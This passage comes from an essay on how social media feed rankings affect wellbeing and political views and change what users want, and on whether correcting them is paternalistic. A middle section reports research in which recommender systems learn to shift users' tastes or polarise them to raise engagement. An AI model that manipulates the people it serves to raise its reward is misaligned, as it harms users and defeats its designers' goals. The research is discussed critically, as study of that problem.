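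Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 per cent) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11 per cent), but rose by 0.32 on X (also about 11 per cent). X's own ranking was not the best possible one for time spent, because outsiders raised it. But the extra minutes don't show that X users were better off, since a feed that was harder to stop scrolling would have the same effect.

### Turning down the extreme accounts

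An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, gave a more encouraging result for users' experience. Brady, Doyle and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 election (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, *Nature*, 2026). They randomly assigned each user one of three feeds: ranked by predicted engagement, in reverse-chronological order, or designed by the researchers to limit the influence of extreme users.

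The new feed showed less toxic content and less moral outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. William Brady, who led the study, takes this as evidence that removing toxic posts need not spoil the experience.

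The study's surveys measured enjoyment of Bluesky, which is not the same as wellbeing, and did not include a general wellbeing scale. The researchers measured enjoyment with four statements, one of which was that the person intended to keep using the platform. They also treated enjoyment as an exploratory outcome, so the finding is more a good reason for another experiment than a settled result.

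The study also cannot show whether people would choose to spend time on the new feed, because its rules required them to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three groups.

In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the team made no top-down decision about the new feed's content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the ranking also penalised toxic posts and promoted constructive ones. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show a regulator how much limiting prolific accounts would achieve by itself.

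Its results are also a reason to be cautious about asking people what they have seen. Before the election, the engagement feed contained more toxic political content than the chronological feed, but its users' estimates of how much of Bluesky was made up of such content were 3.75 percentage points lower. A platform that relied on these estimates would have wrongly concluded that the engagement feed contained less of it.

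### Harm that an average can hide

Suppose a new ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.5 SD for 2 per cent of users and has no effect on anyone else. On a service with 100 million users, it would harm two million people. The average would fall by only 0.01 SD, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that. If the platform knew in advance who the 2 per cent were, it could test the ranking on them alone and detect the harm with 63 people per group.

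Counting the people with very low scores instead would be even less sensitive in this example. If scores follow a bell curve and "very low" means the bottom 2.3 per cent, the test would need roughly 460,000 people per group, because most people who score very low would have done so anyway.

The better method is to decide before the experiment starts which groups are most likely to be affected, and to recruit enough people from each. In the 2020 deactivation study, for example, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, and the estimates for everyone else were less than half as large. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. Researchers who test 20 groups at that threshold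 can expect one false positive even if there is no effect, so the finding about young women needs a new experiment designed to test it.

Average effects can also hide differences between groups. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reported experiences worsened by about 0.050 SD among Democrats and 0.015 SD among other participants. Breaking results down by party, race or sex will still miss people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as those recovering from an eating disorder. All three experiments with wellbeing or emotional outcomes studied adults, so they can't show whether a feed is safe for a 13-year-old.

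### Which measure should count

The measures can disagree, and more data will not always reconcile them. People who left Facebook in 2018 felt better but knew less about the news. A hedonist would call that a gain, while on an objective-list view the lost knowledge is a harm. Harsanyi would have asked whether those people, on reflection, wanted to be better informed.

Adding news to feeds produced a similar conflict, reducing polarization but worsening the experiences users reported. Reducing polarization may benefit a country without benefiting the person who sees the news, so a wellbeing scale shouldn't include it. A platform that adopts it as a goal is asking users to accept a worse experience for other people's benefit, and should tell them so.

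Combining the outcomes into one index hides any disagreement between them, and the weights determine the overall result. The 2020 deactivation study weighted happiness, depression and anxiety equally, which is reasonable for three related feelings. But an index that weighted happiness and news knowledge equally could show no change after an experiment that raised one and lowered the other.

A company can also pick whichever wellbeing measure favours its ranking. If it tests five unrelated scales and the ranking affects none of them, it still has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one significant result. An auditor should therefore ask which measure the company chose before it saw the data, and ask for the results on all the others. Even a clear gain in wellbeing would not settle whether a feed may put wellbeing ahead of what users say they want.

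### Testing a ranking and scoring a post

Wellbeing works best as a check on a whole ranking. A platform could decide in advance how much harm it would tolerate, and launch a new ranking only if an experiment rules out anything worse. If the limit were a loss of 0.05 SD, the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would pass as a group, because the low end of their range is −0.040 SD. If the limit were 0.03 SD, they would fail, even though the best estimate is close to zero. This rule requires the platform to run a large enough experiment, whereas blocking only proven harm would reward it for running a small one.

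The same approach can't produce a score for each post. Suppose a new ranking replaces 20 posts a day for 28 days and improves wellbeing by 0.03 SD. If all 560 replacements contributed equally, each would add about 0.00005 SD, and measuring the effect of one directly would take about 5.5 billion people per group. In practice the contributions would differ, and they might not be additive, since a tenth argument in a row may do more harm than the first.

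A model trained to predict WHO-5 scores from what people watched would have the same problem. It would learn to predict lower scores for people who watch videos about insomnia, because those people tend to sleep badly. Hiding the videos would take help away from people looking for it and would not improve anyone's sleep.

A platform could instead look for a quicker measure that stands in for wellbeing. It would run many large ranking experiments, record the effect of each on survey answers, regret, late-night use and wellbeing, and see which quicker measures changed along with wellbeing across experiments. If rankings that raised next-day ratings of a session also reliably raised wellbeing, the platform could use predicted ratings in its value formula. It would have to keep repeating the wellbeing experiments, because a measure that worked for last year's feed may fail once creators adapt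 to it.

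## Checking whether the feed changes what users want

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the feed has shown them. Platforms that rank by clicks, survey answers or return visits assume that users have preferences to discover, but people's tastes also change with what they watch. A system rewarded for satisfying users can therefore raise its score either by finding videos that suit them or by making them easier to satisfy.

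### One user, a month apart

Suppose a user enjoys calm videos at 6 out of 10 and angry ones at 4. A month of calm videos would leave these ratings unchanged, but a month of angry ones would lower the calm rating to 3 and raise the angry rating to 8. A platform that chooses between the two feeds by users' ratings at the end of the month will choose the angry feed, because 8 is more than 6, even though the user would have chosen the calm feed at the start.

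By the end of the month, nothing in the platform's data looks wrong. The user likes the feed, says so honestly when asked, and would complain if the calm videos came back. Better survey questions would not help, because the user would be answering them after a month of angry videos. Even a careful, well-informed answer, normally good evidence of a reflective preference, may be based on the new tastes. If the platform keeps retraining its survey model on new answers, it will keep fitting the model to users' tastes as the feed changes them.

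How far ahead the platform looks also matters. Suppose it adds up each month's ratings as the user gives them, and the user's tastes change only at the end of the first month. The calm feed earns 6 every month, while the angry feed earns 4 in the first month and 8 in each month after that. Calm is ahead after one month (6 to 4), the two are level after two (12 each), and angry is ahead after three (20 to 18). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simple model in which a user's tastes can change once but not back. If the user's average rating after the change would be higher than any feed could earn without it, a platform that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change.

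Judging a feed over months instead of days can reveal delayed harms, such as the trust that users lose when they keep falling for clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also leaves more time for changes in users' tastes to improve the feed's results, so a platform can't solve the problem by picking the right number of weeks.

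### Software that learns to change its users

A feed can change what users want without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Many recommenders never learn to do the second, because they are trained only on the immediate result of each recommendation. The incentive is still there but hidden from them, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

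Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, in which engineers train many versions of a model side by side and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each version still learns only from immediate results, but the selection favours versions whose earlier recommendations have made their users easier to predict. On a simulated news site, readers became more interested in a topic whenever the top article covered it, and readers with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

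The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it shows only that selection can speed them up. They proposed rotating the versions among separate groups of users, so that no version would benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but failed on the simulated news site. The result may matter even for platforms that don't use this training method, because a company that tests many ranking changes and keeps those with the best numbers is also selecting among versions. Some of the versions it keeps may have scored well because they changed the users.

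The risk is more direct with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement.

In one simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough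 to raise the 40 per cent chance to the limit, those eight would get an average of 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The recommender learned to use this effect, although it was given no information about it. It used roughly the first quarter of each session to infer the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, which they were unlikely to click on, and switched to left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it could not change, it recommended what they already liked.

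The tampering strategy earned only about as many clicks as a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had been most successful. The alternative's random phase would also have polarized some users by accident. Yet repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans caution that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. It shows that software can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real users.

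### Forecasting a shift before launch

An engineer would like to know how a new ranking will change users' tastes before anyone sees it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this from the platform's existing records:

1. Train a model on what past users saw and what they chose. From each user's history, the model estimates their current tastes, and an assumed rule converts those tastes into a predicted choice. Comparing the predictions with real choices improves the estimates.
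2. Let the new ranking pick the next set of items for a user, and let the model simulate the user's choice.
3. Add this simulated step to the user's history, estimate the user's tastes again, and repeat.

Users' tastes change anyway, so the forecast needs something to compare with. The researchers choose two "safe" baselines and treat large departures from them as grounds for investigation, without trying to define a good change. One baseline is the user's initial tastes. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the tastes the user would develop if the recommendations were random. They then ask how much a user with the baseline tastes would have enjoyed the items that the new ranking led the user to choose. Training can reward a ranking for this enjoyment, which penalizes it for satisfying only the tastes it has created.

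The method was tested on simulated users whose tastes lay on a circle. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' tastes into those regions. The table shows each ranking's total score when judged by three sets of tastes.

| Ranking | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
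|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ranking in the top row got the most engagement, but users whose tastes had not changed would have got nothing from it. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper describes this reduction as slight, though a company would probably disagree.

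These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. A platform would instead have to train the ranking on a learned model of its users, and the penalty still worked when the researchers did that. The learned model overestimated the combined score of the ranking without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still put the two rankings in the right order, so a platform could use the model's scores to compare rankings, but not to measure the harm.

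The baselines are also debatable. Random recommendations also shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the rankings without a penalty, and on a platform full of angry posts a random feed would show many of them. In the model, a taste is whatever explains a user's immediate choices, so the method forecasts shifts in revealed preferences. It would miss the change in someone who keeps clicking on the same things but comes to regret it.

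### Whose ratings should count?

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues assume that the platform knows exactly what users want and how each feed would change it. The platform still has to decide which version of the user to serve, and they compare eight rules for making that choice. The middle column of the table applies each rule to six months of calm or angry videos, assuming that without the ranking the user would see equal numbers of both and keep their original tastes.

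| Whose ratings count | Feed chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Angry | Rewards changing tastes whenever later gains exceed the early loss |
| The user's at the end | Angry | Ignores everything the user wanted earlier |
| The user's at the start | Calm | Holds people to tastes they might outgrow |
| Those the user would have had without the ranking | Calm | Gives up on helping people develop better tastes than they would have anyway |
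| The user's at each moment, if tastes develop as they would have without the ranking | Calm | May rule out almost everything the platform could do |
| The user's now, looking one step ahead | Calm | Allows clickbait and other harm that appears later |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of tastes the user could come to have | Equal numbers, as before | Often allows no change at all |

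Four of the rules choose the calm feed, but that is partly because this user started with calm tastes. If someone joins already preferring angry videos, the rule that counts the ratings at the start keeps the feed angry. If that person later tires of the anger, the platform would do best under this rule by drawing them back to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a milder version of the problem. A platform that scored its recommendations against a stored model of each user's tastes would keep showing little politics to someone who had since become interested in it.

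Serving a user's initial wishes can change the user into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His software encourages him, and he becomes a poet but dislikes the life. Judged by his original ambition, the software succeeds for as long as he remains a poet, even if he is miserable.

The last rule in the table, which the researchers propose themselves, allows a ranking only if every version of the user would like it at least as much as no ranking. With equal numbers of calm and angry videos, the feed averages 5 by the user's original tastes and 5.5 by the angrier tastes. Adding angry videos would lower the first average and removing them would lower the second, so the platform has to keep that balance. It could still remove blurred copies of videos, which both versions of the user would dislike.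 Bernheim and Rangel's criterion has the same strength and limit, since it ranks two options only when a person's choices between them do not conflict.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either encourage influence that users may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their analysis assumes full knowledge of people's tastes, so better data would not solve the problem.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

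All of these models assume that feeds can change people. The strongest field evidence that they do comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X to use either its ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so for them the experiment tested the effect of switching to the ranked feed.

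| Users who began on the chronological feed | Assigned to stay | Assigned to switch to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican policy priorities, such as immigration or crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

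An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent range from 0.04 to 0.21. The ranking had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or their wellbeing. Most of the change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

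Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on people's political opinions. That group was three times as large as the group that switched the other way, so a shortage of data is not a good explanation. Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed had 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, while people who left it kept following the accounts they already followed.

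Those follows also shape the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of participants who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of participants who had never switched. Turning off the ranking would therefore not have restored what these users saw before.

This explains how a change of opinion could outlast the ranking, but such a change was not observed in the experiment, because no participants switched the ranking on, then off, and then answered the questions again. The conclusion combines results from two groups who had made different choices before the study, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who seek out a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

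The shift towards conservative views may also be specific to X in 2023. The researchers say the effects depend partly on a platform owner's preferences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative, and that ranking by engagement could favour other views elsewhere.

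### Experiments that found no change of opinion

The three-month tests of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, run during the 2020 American election, also measured political attitudes. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, reports that users with chronological feeds saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers, reports that attitudes also did not change in two related experiments, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts.

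These results are compatible with the findings on X, because they also come from removing a ranking that people had already used, often for years. A few months on a chronological feed did not reverse whatever the ranking had done, but the ranking may still have had an effect. Milli and colleagues add that experiments on individual users cannot detect effects that reach those users through other people's behavior. If a ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people on a chronological feed will read those posts too.

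In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that changing video recommendations affected which videos people watched and for how long, but barely changed their opinions. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, for up to five videos in all. Some got four suggestions split evenly between the two sides of the issue, while others got three from the side of the last video and one from the other. In the fourth, people watched a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small number of vulnerable people.

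Deliberate changes to a ranking can have larger effects than the choice between two existing feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment on X with 1,256 users. Showing people fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democracy made them feel warmer towards the other party, and showing them more made them feel colder. The shift was about as large as the change usually seen over three years in the United States.

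### Changed opinions and changed tastes

These experiments measured political opinions, but a ranking target depends on what people want to see. Someone can change their mind about Ukraine and still want the same mix of news, jokes and cooking. Another person can start wanting to see political arguments without changing any opinions, and only that person's survey answers would mislead a platform as in the angry-video example.

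The follows on X are closer to evidence of changed tastes, but they have another possible explanation. Someone who starts following an activist may have developed a taste for such posts, or may have always liked them and only just found the account. To tell which, researchers could show the activist's posts to people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If those people are as keen to follow the account as people on the ranked feed, the ranking helped users discover it and did not change what they like. Changes in viewing on the imitation YouTube are even weaker evidence, because people who see different suggestions will watch different videos whatever their tastes.

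The best evidence that people's wants changed is that use stayed lower after the payments ended in "Digital Addiction", and that people valued Facebook less after four weeks away from it. But these findings concern the whole app, so they can't show whether a month of angry videos makes people want more of them. None of the experiments described here tested that by asking people to rate the same posts before and after such a month.

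### Acquired tastes and sour grapes

Some shifts in what users want are harmless. If the example used pop songs instead of calm videos and jazz instead of angry ones, with the same numbers, a listener who once rated jazz at 4 would now rate it at 8 and would have lost some interest in pop. Most people would call that an acquired taste. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to make the same point, that two cases can be mathematically identical and still deserve different judgments. The difference must lie in how the change came about, or in what the person has come to want.

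In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how such changes come about. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that a person adjusts to what is available without noticing. He contrasted it with learning and with deliberately training oneself to be content. A user who stops wanting cooking lessons because the feed never shows any may have an adaptive preference. One sign is that the old wish returns when the option does, whereas someone who has learned something rarely goes back. A platform could therefore show the lessons again to a random half of such users and see whether their interest recovers.

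This test does not show that every lasting change is acceptable. A person who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may keep believing it when better sources return. The test also applies to only half of the example. Sour grapes might explain why the rating for calm videos fell from 6 to 3, but not why the rating for angry videos rose from 4 to 8. That rise looks more like a habit.

The feed has not yet influenced a user's earlier self, but that self may lack the experience to judge what the feed offers. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone who has never really listened to jazz has little basis for rating it 4. The later self is not a neutral judge either. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become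 a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but becoming one changed what they care about. The 8 for angry videos has the same problem. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to find out what they would become. A platform could ask users this by offering two weeks of something unfamiliar, with an easy way to return to their old feed.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives every self a say. A person making a decision assigns weights to their past, present and future values and then averages them. If the self at the start gets a weight of *w* and the self after a month gets the rest, the calm feed scores 6 whatever the weights, because both selves would rate it at 6. The angry feed scores:

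4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

The angry feed scores higher if *w* is below one half, and the calm feed scores higher if it is above. The calculation assumes that an 8 means the same to both selves, although someone used to angry videos may just give more extreme ratings. It also gives the platform a higher score for creating a self that is easier to please. Pettigrew's method suits a person planning their own life better than it suits a company that earns more from one of the possible selves.

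### What a platform can monitor

The most direct check is to have people rate the same varied set of posts before and after several months on a feed, and to do the same with a random comparison group on another feed. Suppose ratings of angry videos rise from 4 to 8 in the main group and from 4 to 5 in the comparison group, perhaps because of an election. The feed then accounts for 3 of the 4 points. New users are especially informative because the ranking hasn't yet shaped their tastes or which accounts they follow.

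The platform must also keep track of users who leave. Suppose half its users rate angry videos at 8 and half at 2, for an average of 5. If half of those who dislike them quit, the average among the remaining users rises to 6, although nobody's tastes have changed. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, both users' tastes and the mix of users changed, and a platform cannot distinguish these effects by surveying only current users.

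Between such studies, a platform could score today's feed with both its current survey model and a saved copy of last year's. If the current model predicts that users would call 70 per cent of the posts worth their time and the old one predicts 50 per cent, users' tastes may have changed. The old model may also be less accurate on new topics, so a gap is a reason to ask users directly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans provide a more specific test for recommenders that plan ahead. They say such a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have made different recommendations after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect tastes. An engineer can simulate that world, train a second recommender there and compare the two. Recommendations are suspicious if only the original recommender makes them and users are unlikely to enjoy them now.

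To test whether a shift in tastes is reversible, the platform should do more than switch off the ranking, because the accounts people follow may sustain the shift. It could randomly assign volunteers to the ranked feed, a chronological feed with their current follows, or a chronological feed with the follows they had before the shift. If tastes return to their earlier state only in the last group, the current follows were sustaining the shift.

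These measurements cannot show whether a user minds the change. To find out, a platform could ask new users which kinds of change they would welcome, such as a broader taste in music or a stronger interest in politics, and later show them how their viewing has changed and ask whether they are glad. If a user welcomed the change in advance and is glad of it afterward, there is little reason to interfere. If the user would have refused it at the start but is glad of it now, as with the angry videos, asking again will not settle which answer to follow.

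## Answering the charge of paternalism

A platform that shows people less of what they click on, because it thinks they will be better off, invites the complaint that it is treating adults like children. The complaint is fair about only some ranking changes, and which ones depends on what paternalism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and solely because of a belief that it will do them good.

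The last condition concerns motive, so two companies can make the same change when only one of them is acting paternalistically. A company that demotes arguments because it expects calmer users to return more often is pursuing its own interest. If it demotes them so that users sleep better, it may be acting paternalistically. If it wants to protect the people the posts attack, it is preventing harm to others, which needs a different defence. Companies often have several motives at once. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm told a Tennessee court that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits.

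### From a setting to a ban

Suppose a user often watches arguments late at night. A platform could try to help in any of five ways, listed here from least to most interference.

| What the platform does | Does it interfere? | Has the user consented? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a "fewer arguments" setting | No, it adds a choice | Yes, by switching it on | No |
| Turns the setting on for everyone, with an easy way out | Barely | Not beforehand | Only in a weak sense |
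| Ranks on the user's own survey answers | Barely | Partly, by answering | Usually not |
| Ranks on measured wellbeing, against those answers | Yes, it overrules a stated wish | No | Yes |
| Removes arguments altogether | Yes | No | Yes |

An optional setting raises no moral difficulty, but few people may use it. Instagram's "take a break" feature prompts people to stop after scrolling for a while. According to the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026), very few teenagers used it when it was optional, and Meta has since made it the default on teen accounts.

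Whether a default is paternalistic depends on the definition of paternalism. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call steering people with defaults "libertarian paternalism", because it aims to benefit people and leaves every option open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that "benevolence" would describe it just as well, since an easily reversed default hardly interferes with anyone's liberty. That argument fails if users don't know about the default or can't find how to change it.

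Ranking a feed by a user's survey answers carries out a wish they have expressed, so it is usually a service to them. But most users never answer a survey, and the platform predicts their answers from other people's. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism broadly enough to include interfering with someone's decisions in a way that is indifferent to their values. Hiding bell-ringing videos from an enthusiast because most people find them dull would come closer to that, if the platform did it for the enthusiast's own good.

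Suppose the user says the arguments were worth the time, but the platform demotes them because its experiments suggest that people who are shown more arguments sleep worse. This can limit the user's liberty in practice, even though they can still search for arguments. If they look at 30 posts out of 500 candidates, they won't see a post in the feed that drops from 5th place to 400th, or know it was there. A hidden demotion can therefore be harder to defend than an open ban, although it removes less, because people can at least object to a ban.

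Removing an option is the clearest case of paternalism, unless the user asked for it, as with a time limit they set themselves. Meta had to decide whether to remove Instagram's beauty filters, some of which make people look as if they have had plastic surgery. The Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Meta consulted 18 outside experts, all of whom raised concerns. Meta disabled the filters for a time, but Hinchliffe's *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg concluded a complete ban would be too "paternalistic". The company decided to allow the filters but not to make or recommend any itself. If it stopped recommending them for users' own good, it was still acting on a view of what was good for them, though less forcefully than with a ban.

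### Sugar, bacon and revealed choice

In a December 2019 memo, Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, argued for leaving the choice to users. He posted it for employees only, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Facebook Executive Said The Platform Is Responsible For Trump's Election*, and it leaked a week later. Bosworth rejected the comparison of Facebook to nicotine but thought it was probably like sugar, which is best in moderation. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook executive discusses how the company really helped elect Trump* (2020) quotes him as writing that to "eat sugar and die an early death" is "a valid position". He had admired his grandfather for taking the same view of bacon. Social Media Today quotes another passage, in which he wrote that Facebook's algorithms mainly expose "the desires of humanity itself".

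Bosworth made a moral claim, that adults have the right to make choices that harm them, and a factual claim, that what people do on Facebook shows what they desire. One can accept the moral claim and reject the factual one, which is hard to reconcile with people setting limits on their own use and then exceeding them. The moral claim also applies only to users' own choices, so it doesn't justify Facebook's decisions about how to rank their feeds.

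Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, used to compare social media to chocolate. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he now thinks the algorithms have made the comparison inadequate. They remind him of a grocery store that delivers more chocolate whenever it notices a customer running low. Magid does not want to abolish the algorithms, though. He switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back.

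Zuckerberg defended revealed choice in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman accused Meta and YouTube of addicting her as a child. The Associated Press reports that his "basic assumption" was that people use a product more when it is valuable to them. Ranking by engagement relies on the converse, that a feed is more valuable to people when they use it more. This doesn't follow, because habit, fear of missing out and the urge to keep scrolling also make people use a feed more.

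In Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), Zuckerberg also argued that Meta has no interest in giving people bad experiences. If they were having them, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" The students in the TikTok study provide an answer, since on average they would have paid for everyone to quit but had to be paid to quit alone. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the economist Amartya Sen argued more generally in the 1970s that observing choices is not enough to learn what people prefer, and that "introspection and discussion" are needed too.

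In a recorded deposition for a separate trial in New Mexico, Zuckerberg said that he wanted to make Meta's products better for people "in ways that they want" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He also conceded that time spent had been one of the company's major goals until about 2017. Few critics of engagement ranking would object to improving products in ways people want, but they disagree with Meta about whether to learn what people want by watching them or by asking them.

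### The case against deciding for adults

Faults in the executives' reasoning do not give platforms a right to correct their users. The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin's *Paternalism* identifies two kinds of argument in it. The utilitarian one is that interfering with people for their own good tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this creates only a presumption against interfering, which a platform could overcome by proving that ranking arguments lower in a particular user's feed helps that user.

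Mill also argues that choosing one's own life has value even when one chooses badly. A person's way of living is best, he wrote, "because it is his own mode". Someone who spends Sunday watching strangers argue may be wasting the day, but how to spend it is their choice. This argument would hold even if the platform's measurements were perfect.

Mill did allow some interference. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. A prompt that tells users they have been watching for 40 minutes and asks whether they want to continue is similar, as long as the platform lets them continue if they say yes.

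Platforms also know little about what is good for any one person. Models predict individual survey answers poorly, and the largest public test of alternative rankings did not detect an effect on wellbeing. A company that overrules a user on such evidence is relying on a weak average across many people, while the user knows their own circumstances, such as whether they have to get up early tomorrow.

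Designers can also present their own taste as users' "reflective" preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and sufficient self-control. Someone has to decide what counts as adequate and sufficient. If a designer assumes that anyone who still picks celebrity gossip lacks self-control, no user's answer can count in favour of gossip.

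Class and culture can influence such assumptions. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, someone had to decide which videos counted as trashy. Viewers may lose as much sleep to a three-hour chess stream as to a three-hour gossip stream. If both audiences report equal regret and the platform demotes only the gossip, it is enforcing a taste. Reason's *Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today* (2026) raises a similar worry about the lawsuits, warning that the same legal strategy could work against religious groups and fast food.

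A firm that is allowed to shape feeds for its users' own good could abuse that permission. Suppose a platform demotes links to other websites and explains that people feel worse after following them. That might be true, but the change would also keep people on the platform, and outsiders who can't see the ranking weights couldn't tell which reason led to it. Bosworth describes a similar worry in his memo. As a liberal, he was tempted to use Facebook to prevent Donald Trump's re-election, but he thought of Galadriel in *The Lord of the Rings*, who imagines using the ring righteously but knows it would eventually corrupt her.

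### What people do when they can restrict others

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people use this kind of power when they have nothing to gain from it. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which of three payments a later participant would be allowed to choose. One set of options was:

- €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
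- €4 today and €2 in six months

Participants could also send advice or mark an option as a bad idea, so they could express an opinion without removing anything. They still removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for the most patient one. About 38 per cent of participants never removed anything. Those who imposed restrictions generally believed they were helping.

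The participants don't seem to have been trying to protect others from present bias. Delaying every payment by a week removed any immediate reward to resist, so it should have made them less strict, but they were, if anything, slightly stricter.

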